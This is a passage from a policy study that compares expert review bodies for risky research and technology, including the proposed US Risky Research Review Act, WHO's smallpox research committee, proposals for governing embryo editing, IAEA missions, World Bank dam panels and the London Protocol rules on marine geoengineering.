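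*A Risky Review of Research* (Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz, 2024) criticised an earlier version of the bill, mainly because the board could review any federally funded life sciences project, even one nobody considered high-risk, and a majority of members could add new categories of research to the high-risk list. Both powers remain in the 2025 text. They would let the board catch an experiment that an agency had wrongly classified, but also let it interfere with harmless work.

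The bill could overwhelm a small board. Agencies would have to notify the board at least 30 days before making any life sciences award. Koblentz and his co-authors put federal awards to academic institutions at about $30 billion in 2022. If the average award were $500,000, that would produce 60,000 notices a year. If the board hired the maximum of 25 staff besides its director, each would receive about ten notices every working day.

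The critics also warned of delays of up to 150 days, adding the 30 days' notice to the 120-day review. Under the 2025 text the two periods overlap, because the review period starts when the board receives the notice. An agency that gave exactly 30 days' notice would have to wait at most 90 days beyond its planned award date, provided the board met its deadline. The ban on funding high-risk research without approval would take effect 180 days after enactment, but the section that lets the board give approval would take effect only after 270 days, so the bill as drafted could freeze new awards for such research for three months.

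Commentators also disagree about whether the board would have enough expertise. Koblentz and colleagues feared that broad conflict-of-interest rules would exclude scientists with experience of dangerous experiments. The 2025 text is more flexible for ordinary members. An ethics official would examine such experience as a potential conflict, and the board could ask the member to withdraw from particular cases. But anyone who had taken part in federally funded high-risk research in the previous three years would be barred from serving as executive director. Wain-Hobson thinks the critics exaggerate the shortage of expertise, because the board could afford to consult outside specialists.

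Independence from NIH would give the board closer ties to Congress. Two congressional committees could see all its records, including classified ones, and its members would have to brief them at least every three months. Koblentz and his co-authors thought this could allow political pressure, especially given the bitter dispute over the origins of COVID-19. Congress would need some access to check how the board's nine members used their veto. The greater danger is that politicians could press the board over a particular grant while it was still deciding.

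### Harm and research abroad

The board would have considerable power over foreign laboratories that take American money. If it had existed before the bird flu experiments, it could have refused NIH funding to Fouchier's team in Rotterdam as well as to Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, but it could not have stopped Fouchier from doing the same work with Dutch money. Koblentz and his co-authors feared that the bill would push some researchers towards private or foreign funders who ask fewer questions.

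According to Wain-Hobson, the American Society for Microbiology objected that some foreign laboratories pose a far greater risk than American ones because their oversight is weaker. He replied that the United States has no jurisdiction over those laboratories and should first address the problems at home. Both points support some international arrangement alongside the board.

Foreigners would have little say in the board's decisions. The bill makes a project's foreign location a factor in the review but does not expressly mention harm to people abroad. Members could treat such harm as a threat to public health, though nothing would oblige them to give it any particular weight. Members and staff would have to be US citizens, but the board could appoint foreign specialists to a scientific advisory panel, where they could help check the evidence without having a vote.

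The bill has moved slowly. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by 8 votes to 1 in September 2024. It approved the current one by 11 to 2 on 30 July 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 17 September 2025, and the legislative tracker Congress Docket's page *Risky Research Review Act* still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

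## How international panels have worked

The American panels answer to one government, even when they judge work that could harm people abroad. International panels with a say over individual experiments are rare. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has run one for research on live smallpox virus since 1999. In 2020 an international commission designed a more elaborate system to oversee gene editing in human embryos, but it remains a proposal.

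### The smallpox committee's mandate

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. Vaccination ended its natural spread in 1977, but a year later a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or gave them up. Since the mid-1980s WHO has authorised only two collections of the virus. One is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other, originally in Moscow, is now at VECTOR, a Russian state institute near Novosibirsk.

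In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting at which member states set WHO's policy, agreed that both countries should destroy the virus. In May 1999 it let them keep it for research until 2002 at the latest. It also asked WHO's director-general to appoint a group of experts. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), their main task was to establish what research, if any, was needed before states could agree on a date for destruction. They were also to plan that research, arrange for other countries to receive the results, and outline a schedule of inspections. The Assembly kept the decision on destruction for itself.

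The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research first met in Geneva in December 1999, with 16 members and ten advisers, to discuss research on the virus that causes smallpox. It approved a programme that included sequencing more strains, testing diagnostic kits and looking for antiviral drugs. It also wanted an animal model, an animal that develops a disease like human smallpox, so that researchers could test drugs they could not try on patients. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) records that the committee insisted the work should "under no circumstances" continue beyond 2002.

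Two years later the committee changed its mind and recommended extending the deadline, because the animal model and the drugs were unfinished. The Assembly agreed in May 2002. According to the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), it would set a new date only when the research allowed states to reach a consensus. The Assembly still called the retention temporary, though it no longer had an end date.

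### How a proposal gets approved

At its first meeting, the committee recommended that a scientific subcommittee of five of its own members review proposals. The two repositories, where all approved work would take place, would each have one representative among the five.

Scientists would send a proposal to the subcommittee before applying for funding. The subcommittee would have four weeks to check that the work fitted the committee's research priorities and would finish on time. Besides WHO's approval, the scientists would need permission from the repository where they wanted to work, and they would have to find a funder, since the Assembly had left funding to governments and other bodies.

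The review can be very detailed. In its report on the committee's November 2021 meeting, WHO (2022) listed 12 approved projects using the virus, five at VECTOR and seven at CDC. One CDC project tested whether mice carrying human cells could serve as an animal model. WHO had approved part of it in 2019 and given further approval in 2020. In one experiment, all the untreated mice died. The antiviral drug tecovirimat was fully effective only if treatment began on the day of infection, and half of the mice treated later died.

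CDC wanted to repeat the experiment with a 21-day course of the drug instead of a 14-day one, or with another strain of mouse. Committee members generally liked both ideas, but even a change in the length of treatment needed WHO's approval, so CDC submitted a formal request to amend the project. Britain's HSE, by contrast, may accept a single notification for a whole programme of work.

The repositories also tell the committee how much they use the virus. CDC reported 28 uses for 2021, 25 of them for developing antibody treatments. Members can see from such figures whether a project is growing beyond what WHO approved, but they depend on the repositories to report honestly.

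The subcommittee has refused at least one proposal. All the live-virus proposals it approved in 2013–2014 were extensions of existing projects. It received one new proposal and did not approve it, according to WHO's summary of the committee's October 2014 meeting. The summary does not identify the applicant or explain the decision. The refusal reveals little about how the subcommittee would treat a project that one of the two governments badly wanted.

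### Who the members are

In April 2026 WHO listed 17 members, including the chair, David Ulaeto of Britain's defence science laboratory. They came from 12 countries.

| WHO region | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | Germany 2, Spain 2, Israel 1, United Kingdom 1 |
| Americas | 5 | United States 3, Brazil 1, Canada 1 |
| Western Pacific | 4 | Australia 2, China 1, Japan 1 |
| Africa | 1 | Republic of the Congo 1 |
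| Eastern Mediterranean | 1 | Pakistan 1 |
| South-East Asia | 0 | None |

The same page describes the committee as having members from all WHO regions, but nobody on the list came from South-East Asia. That region includes India and Bangladesh, where smallpox was still spreading in the 1970s. Europe and the Americas together had 11 of the 17 members.

CDC and VECTOR each have a separate representative. Russia is therefore represented on the committee but has no ordinary member, while the United States has three. One of the three, Inger Damon, used to head the CDC division that handles the most dangerous pathogens, and represented the agency on the committee in 2021. Another, George Korch, used to run an American biodefence centre. Members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. In 2021, five ordinary members declared that they worked for government agencies.

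Still, 14 of the 17 members are not from the United States, and none is from Russia, so neither host country can outvote the rest of the committee on a proposal from its own repository. None of the American panels gives foreign countries that kind of influence.

### The vote to alter the virus

In November 2004 the committee voted to let researchers genetically engineer smallpox virus for the first time. They would insert a gene for a protein that glows green, so that automated equipment could quickly detect whether a drug was stopping the virus from growing. Geoffrey Smith, the virologist who chaired the meeting, told Walgate (*Gene manipulation for variola?*) that this would make screening 10 or 100 times faster and that the committee had attached many conditions. Neither he nor WHO would say who had proposed the experiment.

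According to Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, the committee also recommended letting laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20 per cent of the virus's genome, and letting the two repositories put smallpox genes, one at a time, into other viruses. All the recommendations still needed WHO's approval.

The arguments for the marker gene were mostly technical. Faster screening could produce drugs sooner and would make the work safer for researchers. But the vote set a precedent, because a committee that existed to help states agree on when to destroy the virus was now recommending that scientists modify it. Campaigners complained in *The Genetic Engineering of Smallpox* that a few countries, and scientists with a personal interest in the research, dominated the committee, and they blamed American pressure for the vote.

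Before the Assembly met in May 2005, WHO sent governments a report, *Destruction des stocks de virus variolique* (2005), which restated that the Assembly had allowed the virus to remain only for research with practical results and a time limit. The director-general, Lee Jong-wook, advised against putting smallpox genes into related viruses but took no position on the marker gene, according to Third World Network's *WHO Director General Questions Smallpox Recommendation* (2005). Third World Network, a campaigning organisation based in Malaysia, opposed the experiments.

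Hammond and Lim's *No WHA Endorsement of Genetically Engineered Smallpox virus* (2005) reported that South Africa, supported by Zimbabwe, called at the Assembly for a more representative and transparent task team to reassess the research. Rich countries also objected, including Canada and the Netherlands, according to Third World Network's *NGOs Call on WHO to Address Concerns, Reconsider Recommendations* (2005).

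Accounts of the outcome differ in emphasis. The BMJ's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* described the green marker gene as something researchers might still use, while Third World Network insisted that states had reached no consensus and had not approved the experiments. *WHO establishes smallpox vaccine reserve*, in the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, helps to explain the difference. It reported that member states had "noted" the director-general's report, which asked the committee to reconsider the transfer of genes to related viruses. States can note a report without endorsing everything in it, so the marker gene's status remained uncertain.

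Third World Network's *Smallpox Eradication* (2012) says that the committee's approval for genetic engineering of the smallpox virus was withdrawn after the debate, and that WHO made the committee more regionally balanced and its work more transparent. In 2007 the Assembly banned genetic engineering of the virus, according to Lim's *WHA Agrees on “Major Review” of Smallpox Virus Research* (2007). It also ordered a major review of the research programme for 2010, as WHO's later summary of the Assembly's decisions, *Smallpox eradication*, confirms.

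So governments in effect overruled the panel on a question of acceptable risk, even though it had judged the technique useful. That is a reasonable division of labour, and it worked partly because the committee reports to a body in which every member state can speak. If a purely national panel had reviewed the same experiment, South Africa would have had no formal opportunity to object.

### An extension that never ended

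The Assembly has found it much harder to settle the original question of destroying the smallpox virus. In 2007, developing countries pressed for a destruction date while the United States and Russia resisted one, according to *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, CIDRAP.

For the 2010 review, WHO used a second panel as well as the committee. According to WHO's *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme (AGIES)* (2010), the committee commissioned a survey of the science, and the independent group then reviewed the programme. Third World Network reported that the group found no compelling public health reason to keep the virus, whereas the scientific survey, largely by American and Russian government scientists, was less clear. Third World Network wanted the virus destroyed,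 so its summary may overstate how decisive the group was. Still, appointing people without a stake in the programme was a sensible check on a committee that had supervised it for a decade.

In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that both countries should eventually destroy the virus, but set no date. Third World Network then accused the committee of approving research it had itself called unnecessary. For example, the committee had concluded that existing diagnostic tests were adequate, yet it let American researchers use live virus to develop more.

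The case for the committee is stronger than its critics allow. By 2021 regulators had approved two smallpox drugs that work in different ways, meeting a need the Assembly discussed in 2019. Smallpox research also produced drugs and vaccines for mpox, a related disease that is spreading now. A committee that refused every extension might have prevented some of these benefits. But new research can always produce further benefits, so a panel that asks only whether more work would be useful will rarely find a reason to stop.

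By 2024 the committee advised by consensus that the two countries should keep the virus. The Assembly endorsed that advice and planned to review the matter by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The committee met every year from at least 2017 to November 2024, when it held its 26th meeting, the latest on WHO's list.

### Inspections and mutual suspicion

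WHO also sends teams to inspect the two repositories. The first inspections took place in October 1999 and February 2000, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). The Assembly's 2007 resolution requires an inspection every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 between 2009 and May 2026, eight at CDC and seven at VECTOR.

The schedule has sometimes slipped. Inspectors visited VECTOR in early 2019 and did not return until October 2023. WHO postponed a visit from December 2021 to 2022 so that inspectors would be available, but the list contains no VECTOR inspection in 2022 either. Travel, staffing and politics can all disrupt a panel's monitoring.

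Either government can refuse WHO's inspectors, so both must see some advantage in admitting them, mainly that each learns about the other. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, said in Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a news article on the American withdrawal from WHO, that the United States needs to be part of WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory. CDC staff have taken part in inspections at VECTOR. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has twice inspected the CDC laboratory, thought the arrangement lowered suspicion of illicit work and kept people talking.

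Accepting the committee's review probably also helps the United States and Russia politically, because many countries wanted the virus destroyed and the review makes it easier to defend keeping it. The committee almost always approves their work, so the review rarely hinders them. That makes the arrangement stable, but no important refusal has yet tested it.

Inspection covers only the virus that WHO knows about. In 2014 CDC told the committee that forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in another American laboratory, and tests showed that the virus was viable. According to Talk With Rattan, an American intelligence assessment concluded that Russia was probably hiding some virus for military use. WHO's rules on smallpox DNA are also difficult to enforce. Third World Network reported that an unnamed American company had put a short piece of smallpox DNA into a related virus without permission.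 The company was asked to destroy the modified virus.

### Could WHO enforce a refusal?

WHO officially describes its role as advisory, but Talk With Rattan reports that it can grant or refuse permission for an experiment. Both descriptions are partly right. CDC and VECTOR treat WHO's approval as a requirement, and their reports to the committee give the year each project received it. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and WHO has no police or courts to enforce them. If a government went ahead with a project that WHO had refused, WHO could report it to the Assembly, and other states could protest.

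American law makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus but exempts anyone acting under the authority of the health secretary. The law therefore allows the government to stop a private laboratory, but it would not stop the government itself from running an experiment that WHO had rejected.

The American withdrawal from WHO has strained the arrangement. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and a week later his administration ordered CDC to stop working with WHO. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). WHO's rules require a departing state to pay its debts first, as CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* notes, but the United States still owed nearly $280 million for 2024 and 2025.

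In March 2026 a group of senators asked the administration whether it still recognised WHO's role in smallpox inspections, and whether CDC staff could still join visits to VECTOR. In their letter, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), they warned that American non-compliance would give Russia an excuse to stop complying too.

Less than seven weeks later, WHO inspectors visited the CDC repository in Atlanta, from 27 April to 1 May. They found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to address other points, according to WHO (2026). The United States had left the organisation but still let it inspect one of its most sensitive laboratories. WHO had also inspected VECTOR in November 2025, so each side had a recent report on the other's repository.

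This is encouraging, but an inspection is easier to accept than a veto. The United States no longer has a vote in the Assembly, which sets the limits on research, and future administrations may see less reason to respect limits they did not help set. The last committee meeting that WHO lists took place before Trump gave notice, so there is no published case of the committee reviewing a new American proposal since the withdrawal.

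The committee also works in unusually favourable conditions, because it supervises one virus in two known buildings and each owner wants to watch the other. Few other dangerous undertakings are so concentrated. If thousands of laboratories could do the work, a panel would need national regulators to find and control most of it. The 2020 proposal for embryo editing started from that premise.

### A divided system for embryo editing

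In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Such edits are heritable, meaning that the children can pass them on to later generations. Scientists widely condemned the work as premature and unsafe, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. After the announcement, the leading scientific academies of the US and Britain, the National Academies and the Royal Society, convened an international commission with 18 members from ten countries.

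In its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the commission concluded that no one should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without introducing unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. If they ever could, it recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected child genetically related to them both. If both partners have sickle cell disease, for example, all their embryos would normally inherit it, so choosing among embryos would not help.

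The commission divided the work of review among three bodies.

| Body | What it would decide or assess | Force of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Whether to permit a proposed use in its country | Binding in that country |
| International Scientific Advisory Panel | Whether the evidence on safety and effectiveness is good enough | Advisory |
| Second international body | Whether a new class of use might be acceptable, and under what conditions | Advisory |

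Suppose a clinic applied to treat the couple with sickle cell disease. The scientific panel would assess whether laboratory research met the necessary standards, and the national regulator would consider the panel's findings before deciding. After any births, the panel would review data on the children's health so regulators elsewhere could learn from the results.

Editing embryos to lower their risk of heart disease, by contrast, would be a new class of use, because many genes and habits affect heart disease and the parents could have children without editing. The second body would define the proposed class, organise public discussion and recommend whether countries should consider allowing it. It would describe the research clinics needed to do beforehand only after completing those steps.

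### Why the commission split the work

The division separates questions of reliability from questions of acceptability. An editing technique that causes unwanted mutations in Britain will also cause them in Japan, so one group of specialists can assess it for everyone. Whether parents should be allowed to alter a healthy embryo depends on religion, law and attitudes to disability, which vary between countries, so the commission wanted the second body to include people with more varied expertise and experience.

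The split also leaves the final decision with governments that have legal power over clinics. A country could ban heritable editing, whatever either international body advised. In the smallpox system, WHO approves each project, but here the international panel would mostly assess a technology and leave individual applications to the national regulator. That would keep the panel's workload manageable if many clinics applied.

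The weakness is that a permissive country could ignore the advice. The commission wanted national decisions to take account of an independent international assessment, but its design includes no penalty for governments that don't. Parents could travel to that country and return home with an edited child, whose descendants could live anywhere. The commission also recommended an international mechanism for reporting rogue work, but it would pass concerns to national authorities, so it would help only where they were willing to act.

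Critics such as the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, made the more basic objection that the commission was describing how to bring heritable editing to the clinic before the public had decided whether to allow it. The commission had already said that it took no position on whether countries should permit heritable editing, and had asked each country to hold a wide public debate first. But it is difficult to separate how a trial should be done from whether it should be allowed. Once an official panel has published the standards for a first trial, scientists have a target to work towards, and it becomes harder to justify refusing them after they have met it.

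The boundary between the two international bodies could also cause disputes. An applicant would prefer to present an unusual case as part of an approved class to avoid the broader debate. Somebody would have to decide whether a moderately serious disease qualified as "serious", which looks like a medical judgement but involves a value judgement. The smallpox committee faced a similar problem with the marker gene, which scientists could present as a laboratory convenience but many governments saw as a new kind of experiment.

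### WHO's 2021 framework

WHO appointed its own expert committee on genome editing after He's announcement. In July 2021 it published a governance framework and a set of recommendations. These cover heritable editing as well as edits to existing patients' cells that are not passed on to their children.

The framework is mainly a guide for countries that need to write or improve their rules. It describes how laws, research funders, ethics committees, professional bodies and journals can each control part of the work. Under the recommendations, WHO would develop its international registry of clinical trials and help create a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered or unsafe research. The recommendations also cover patients and researchers who travel to countries with weaker rules.

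A government can use WHO's guidance at once, whereas the commission's design requires waiting for others to agree on a new institution. But WHO's approach provides much less independent review. A regulator can learn from a registry that a trial exists, but not whether the laboratory evidence justifies starting one. WHO's framework set up neither a scientific panel to judge that evidence nor a body to approve new classes of use.

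Neither of the commission's two international bodies appears to exist. In March 2023 the organisers of an international genome-editing summit in London said that the governance needed for responsible heritable editing was still not in place. There has been little pressure to create it. Most countries with rules on heritable editing prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos, so their regulators have no applications to send to a panel. If one of these countries legalised the practice, it would have to assemble its own experts or use an existing organisation that had them.

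## Using existing bodies or mixing national and foreign members

An existing organisation can supply experts much sooner than governments can create a new one. WHO's smallpox committee first met about seven months after the World Health Assembly asked for it. WHO already had staff, a headquarters and long experience with both countries that held the virus. The international bodies that the embryo-editing commission proposed had none of these advantages.

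An existing organisation also brings its original purpose. WHO exists to protect health, so its members could reasonably object if it began to review particle colliders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) knows a great deal about reactors but has a reason to want them built. Its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) give its main statutory objective as "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. CERN's safety group similarly had a reason to want CERN's collider to run.

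Disputes between member states can also disrupt a panel's work. For instance, the United States gave up its vote on the limits of smallpox research by leaving WHO.

### Courts, a new agency or the United Nations

Arvidsson compares three possible reviewers: a court, a new international agency and an existing international organisation. In Arvidsson's view, a judge could use the deficiency factors to test a risk assessment without being scientifically literate, though scientific literacy might help.

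A new agency could act without waiting for a lawsuit. The treaty that created it could require companies, research institutions and individuals to assess their risks in advance, register their projects and apply for authorisation. Arvidsson prefers this option because governments could design the agency for the purpose and it could draw on the growing study of existential risk. The thesis does not specify the agency's powers, and it quotes Ord's view that it is still very unclear whether such institutions should advise or regulate.

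Among existing organisations, Arvidsson looks mainly to the United Nations. Wilson has suggested that WHO could monitor extinction risks from biotechnology. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (a different Wilson) have proposed a UN body to recommend which existential risks deserve more resources. The UN's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* proposed a Futures Laboratory to help report on catastrophic risks. All of these proposals involve monitoring risks and setting priorities. To review a particular experiment, the UN would also need access to confidential documents, deadlines and some influence over the applicant, and member states would have to agree to each of these.

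In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered which organisation could draft a treaty. The table summarises their view of four candidates at the time.

| Organisation | Advantages | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Experience of initiating treaties; work on biosafety, nanotechnology and geoengineering | Engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its mandate |
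| WHO | Work on genetic engineering and nanotechnology | Tight budget; AI and geoengineering fall outside public health |
| UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency | A commission of 18 scholars on the ethics of technology | Usually promotes non-binding rules |
| OECD, a group of developed economies | Scientific and economic influence | Only 34 members, against the UN's 193 |

Wilson and Baum thought a new body was perhaps the best option, because the existing ones covered the risks imperfectly. An existing organisation could create it, as the UN's Economic and Social Council created a forum on forests, and UNEP, WHO and others could take part. Wilson and Baum also warned of "treaty fatigue", because some poor countries lack the resources to administer more treaties and some rich ones do not want to pay for them.

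Their comparison applies only partly to an authorisation panel. The OECD's small membership is a serious drawback for a global treaty, which needs nearly every country. It matters less for a panel that checks a calculation, because the panel needs a few excellent specialists, many of whom already work in OECD countries. A narrow mandate is a problem for both tasks. If UNEP advised against an AI project, the developer could answer that AI was outside UNEP's mandate.

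### Foreign reviewers for a national regulator

The IAEA already organises reviews in which foreign experts examine the national bodies that license reactors. A government usually requests a review two or three years in advance. Its regulators compare their work with the IAEA's safety standards, then send the agency the results and an initial action plan. The IAEA assembles a team of senior regulators from other countries, who interview their counterparts and visit sites. They examine how the country authorises, assesses and inspects nuclear facilities, and how it writes and enforces its rules.

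The team makes *recommendations* on matters covered by the IAEA's safety requirements and *suggestions* for improvements that those requirements do not demand. It can also record good practices for other countries to copy. The government receives the report and draws up an action plan. A follow-up mission checks progress, normally within four years. The IAEA considers it good practice to have a full review every ten years, but each country decides whether to request one.

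In 2010 a team of 20 experts spent two weeks with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and visited two nuclear plants. The team made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and noted 25 good practices, according to the NRC, which put the report on its public website. A mission to Britain in October 2019 covered 15 regulatory bodies in 11 days. Its report could be published only if ministers agreed, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019). The government published the report and its own response in July 2020. A follow-up mission in January 2024 found progress but also continuing difficulty in recruiting staff, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*.

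The host has considerable control over what the reviewers see. It identifies information that must stay confidential, and it can ask the IAEA to leave particular agencies or facilities out of the review. The host should justify such a request, and the IAEA then calls the mission "limited-scope".

Reviewers can also be too generous. A 2007 mission to Japan found the nuclear regulator effectively independent, although it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The mission suggested only that the law could make the separation clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan abolished that regulator and set up a new one outside the ministry.

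A mission does not decide whether a particular reactor should get a licence. A similar mission for biology could ask why British law does not require HSE to consult its scientific committee even on the most dangerous class of work, but it could not tell HSE whether to consent to a particular planned experiment.

### Expert panels for dams

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, requires an independent panel for each of the more dangerous new dams it supports. Its *ESS4. Community Health and Safety* (2022) requires one for every dam at least 15 metres high and for dams between 5 and 15 metres high that hold more than 3 million cubic metres. A smaller dam also needs a panel if it has special risks, for instance if it stands in an earthquake zone or holds toxic waste. For other small dams, qualified engineers design the safety measures.

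The borrower appoints at least three experts, whom the Bank must find acceptable. For high-hazard dams, the members must have "recognized international expertise", but they need not be foreigners. The borrower also contracts the panel and provides its administrative support, so the experts' fees come from the government whose dam they are reviewing. The Bank's power to reject candidates makes it harder for the borrower to choose compliant ones, but members still have an interest in being hired again.

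The panel starts work as early as possible in the planning and meets periodically during site investigation, design, construction, reservoir filling and the start of operations. The borrower must give it the relevant documents, according to the Bank's guidance note *Community Health and Safety* (2020). The borrower must also send its emergency plan to the panel and the Bank at least a year before it expects to begin filling the reservoir. This leaves time to change the plan if, for example, the panel finds that it would leave a downstream town without a warning.

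After each meeting, the participating members sign a report with their conclusions and recommendations. The borrower must give the Bank a copy, and the Bank normally sends an observer to the meetings, so a borrower would find it hard to hide an unwelcome finding. The dam rules do not require anyone to publish the report, so people living below the dam may never see it.

The panel only advises, and the borrower may reject its recommendations. But the World Bank (2020) makes its environmental and social requirements mandatory for projects it supports through this type of loan, so a borrower that ignored a serious safety warning could put its funding at risk. The borrower may disband the panel only if filling and start-up have gone without significant difficulty and the Bank confirms that it has no objection.

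A regional organisation can recruit experts in a similar way. The West Africa Power Pool's *Terms of Reference for the Recruitment of the Environmental and Social Panel* (2024) describe a panel for dam and hydropower projects. The draft is dated 8 February 2024, and the Bank presumably approved it about a month later, since it carries a note of no objection dated 8 March. This panel covers environmental and social effects, whereas the Bank's dam rules mainly concern engineering.

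### Permits for marine geoengineering

An amendment to the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping waste at sea, comes closer to an authorisation panel. The treaty's parties adopted it in October 2013 to control *marine geoengineering*, which means deliberately altering natural processes in the sea, for instance to slow climate change. They meet at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

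So far the amendment lists only ocean fertilisation, which adds nutrients to stimulate the growth of plankton. A Norwegian institute might want to spread iron in the ocean for this purpose, in a place where currents could carry the effects into Icelandic waters. Under the IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), the application would go through these steps:

1. Norway checks that the project is legitimate scientific research. It may not permit any other ocean fertilisation.
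2. The institute describes its methods, the scale of the experiment and the expected risks. It must also have enough money to finish, avoid any direct profit from the experiment and commit itself to publishing the results.
3. Norway notifies Iceland and any other countries that might be affected, and consults them during the assessment. It should also seek their consent.
4. Norway should consider any advice from independent international experts, who can check the institute's data. Iceland may seek such advice too.
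5. The assessment predicts the consequences, including those across borders. If there is too little information to determine the likely effects, Norway must stop considering the project.
6. Norway may issue a permit only after completing the consultation and setting requirements for monitoring and risk management. It should review the permit regularly.

Norway would have to seek Iceland's consent, but the text does not require Iceland to give it. The duty on expert advice is also weak, because a government should consider "any advice" but nothing expressly obliges it to ask for advice or follow it. The fifth step gives the strongest protection, because a lack of evidence stops the project even if no expert has shown that it is dangerous.

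The amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the treaty's parties to enter into force. The treaty had 43 parties in 2013, according to MarineLink's *Marine Geo-engineering to be Regulated*, so 29 would have had to accept it. The IMO's web page *Marine geoengineering*, whose timeline runs to October 2023, lists only six acceptances, by Britain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Germany.

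The arrangements for expert advice were also unfinished when the parties adopted the text. In 2014 they set up a group to work out how a roster of advisers would operate. Parties to the Protocol, parties to the older London Convention and observers may nominate people to the roster. A government with a difficult application could then consult the roster instead of searching for experts itself, though nominators may favour their own allies.

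Governments have meanwhile relied on resolutions and guidance. At a meeting from 5 to 9 October 2026, they adopted frameworks for assessing research on ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances to seawater, and sinking plant matter. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that proposals must include peer review and that governments will decide case by case. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) points out that the frameworks do not give general permission for commercial projects.

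### How much the state can control

| | IAEA missions | World Bank dam panels | London Protocol amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Working system | Working system | Adopted text, not in force on the figures above |
| Who chooses the experts | IAEA | Borrower, with the Bank's agreement | The permitting state or an affected state may consult them |
| Who sees confidential data | Reviewers, within limits agreed with the host | Panel receives relevant documents; Bank receives its reports | No specific rule on secrets |
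| Is the advice published? | Britain and the United States have published theirs | The dam rules do not require it | The amendment does not require it |
| If the state ignores the advice | A follow-up mission can report the lack of progress | The Bank can put pressure on the borrower through the loan | Other states can protest, but the experts have no veto |

States and borrowers have the most to lose under the World Bank's rules, because the Bank controls money they want. The IAEA and the London Protocol rely more on governments' concern for their reputations, which is a weak incentive if nobody outside government sees the advice. None of these texts imposes a duty to publish the experts' opinion and the reasons for rejecting it, which is the rule that would help most. A legislature that borrowed one of these arrangements for authorisation decisions would need to add that duty. Officials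 could remove dangerous details from the published version if the experts confirmed that it still represented their conclusions fairly.

### Choosing an arrangement

Peer-review missions suit tiers with many similar undertakings, where other countries mainly want to know whether the regulator is competent. They require common standards to review against. The government institutes that test AI models already work together in a network, and could review one another once they had common standards. A review every ten years is far too infrequent for the top tier, because a single bad authorisation between missions could be disastrous. But states could refuse to recognise another country's authorisations unless its regulator had recently hosted a mission and published the report.

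A panel like the World Bank's suits a project that takes years and changes during that time. At CERN, a panel with the right to see each version of the collider's safety case could have examined every change. The arrangement also needs an outside body that offers something the applicant cannot easily get elsewhere. A rich country can build a dam without the World Bank, and a private American laboratory can avoid the new federal panel by declining public money. For an authorisation decision, the regulator should appoint the panel itself and charge the applicant a fee, so that the experts do not depend on the applicant for work.

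The London Protocol's procedure suits cases where harm would reach only a few identifiable countries. Norway, for example, could explain an experiment to Iceland in a few meetings. But if a virus could cause a pandemic, nearly 200 governments would have a claim to be consulted, and sending them all the details could help somebody misuse the virus. The affected countries would need a small group of experts to examine the case on their behalf.

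On a mixed panel, the regulator would keep its legal powers, while foreign members could question the applicant and hear the whole argument instead of commenting on a finished assessment. A Canadian member of the American reactor committee, for example, would have read the committee's warning about Fermi 1 when the public could not. The European Union's scientific panel on AI can include some experts from outside the bloc.

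Reserving seats for foreign members achieves little if the host state fills them with people who already agree with it. An international organisation or the affected countries could nominate candidates instead, perhaps from a roster like the one planned for marine geoengineering. The foreign members would still need enough votes to affect the outcome. On a panel of nine with three reserved seats, the six national members could approve an undertaking by simple majority even if every foreign member objected. If approval needed seven votes, at least one foreign member would have to agree. A government intent on a particular project would probably resist that rule, but one that wanted its neighbours to trust its authorisations would have a reason to accept it.

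## Appointing members and reaching a decision

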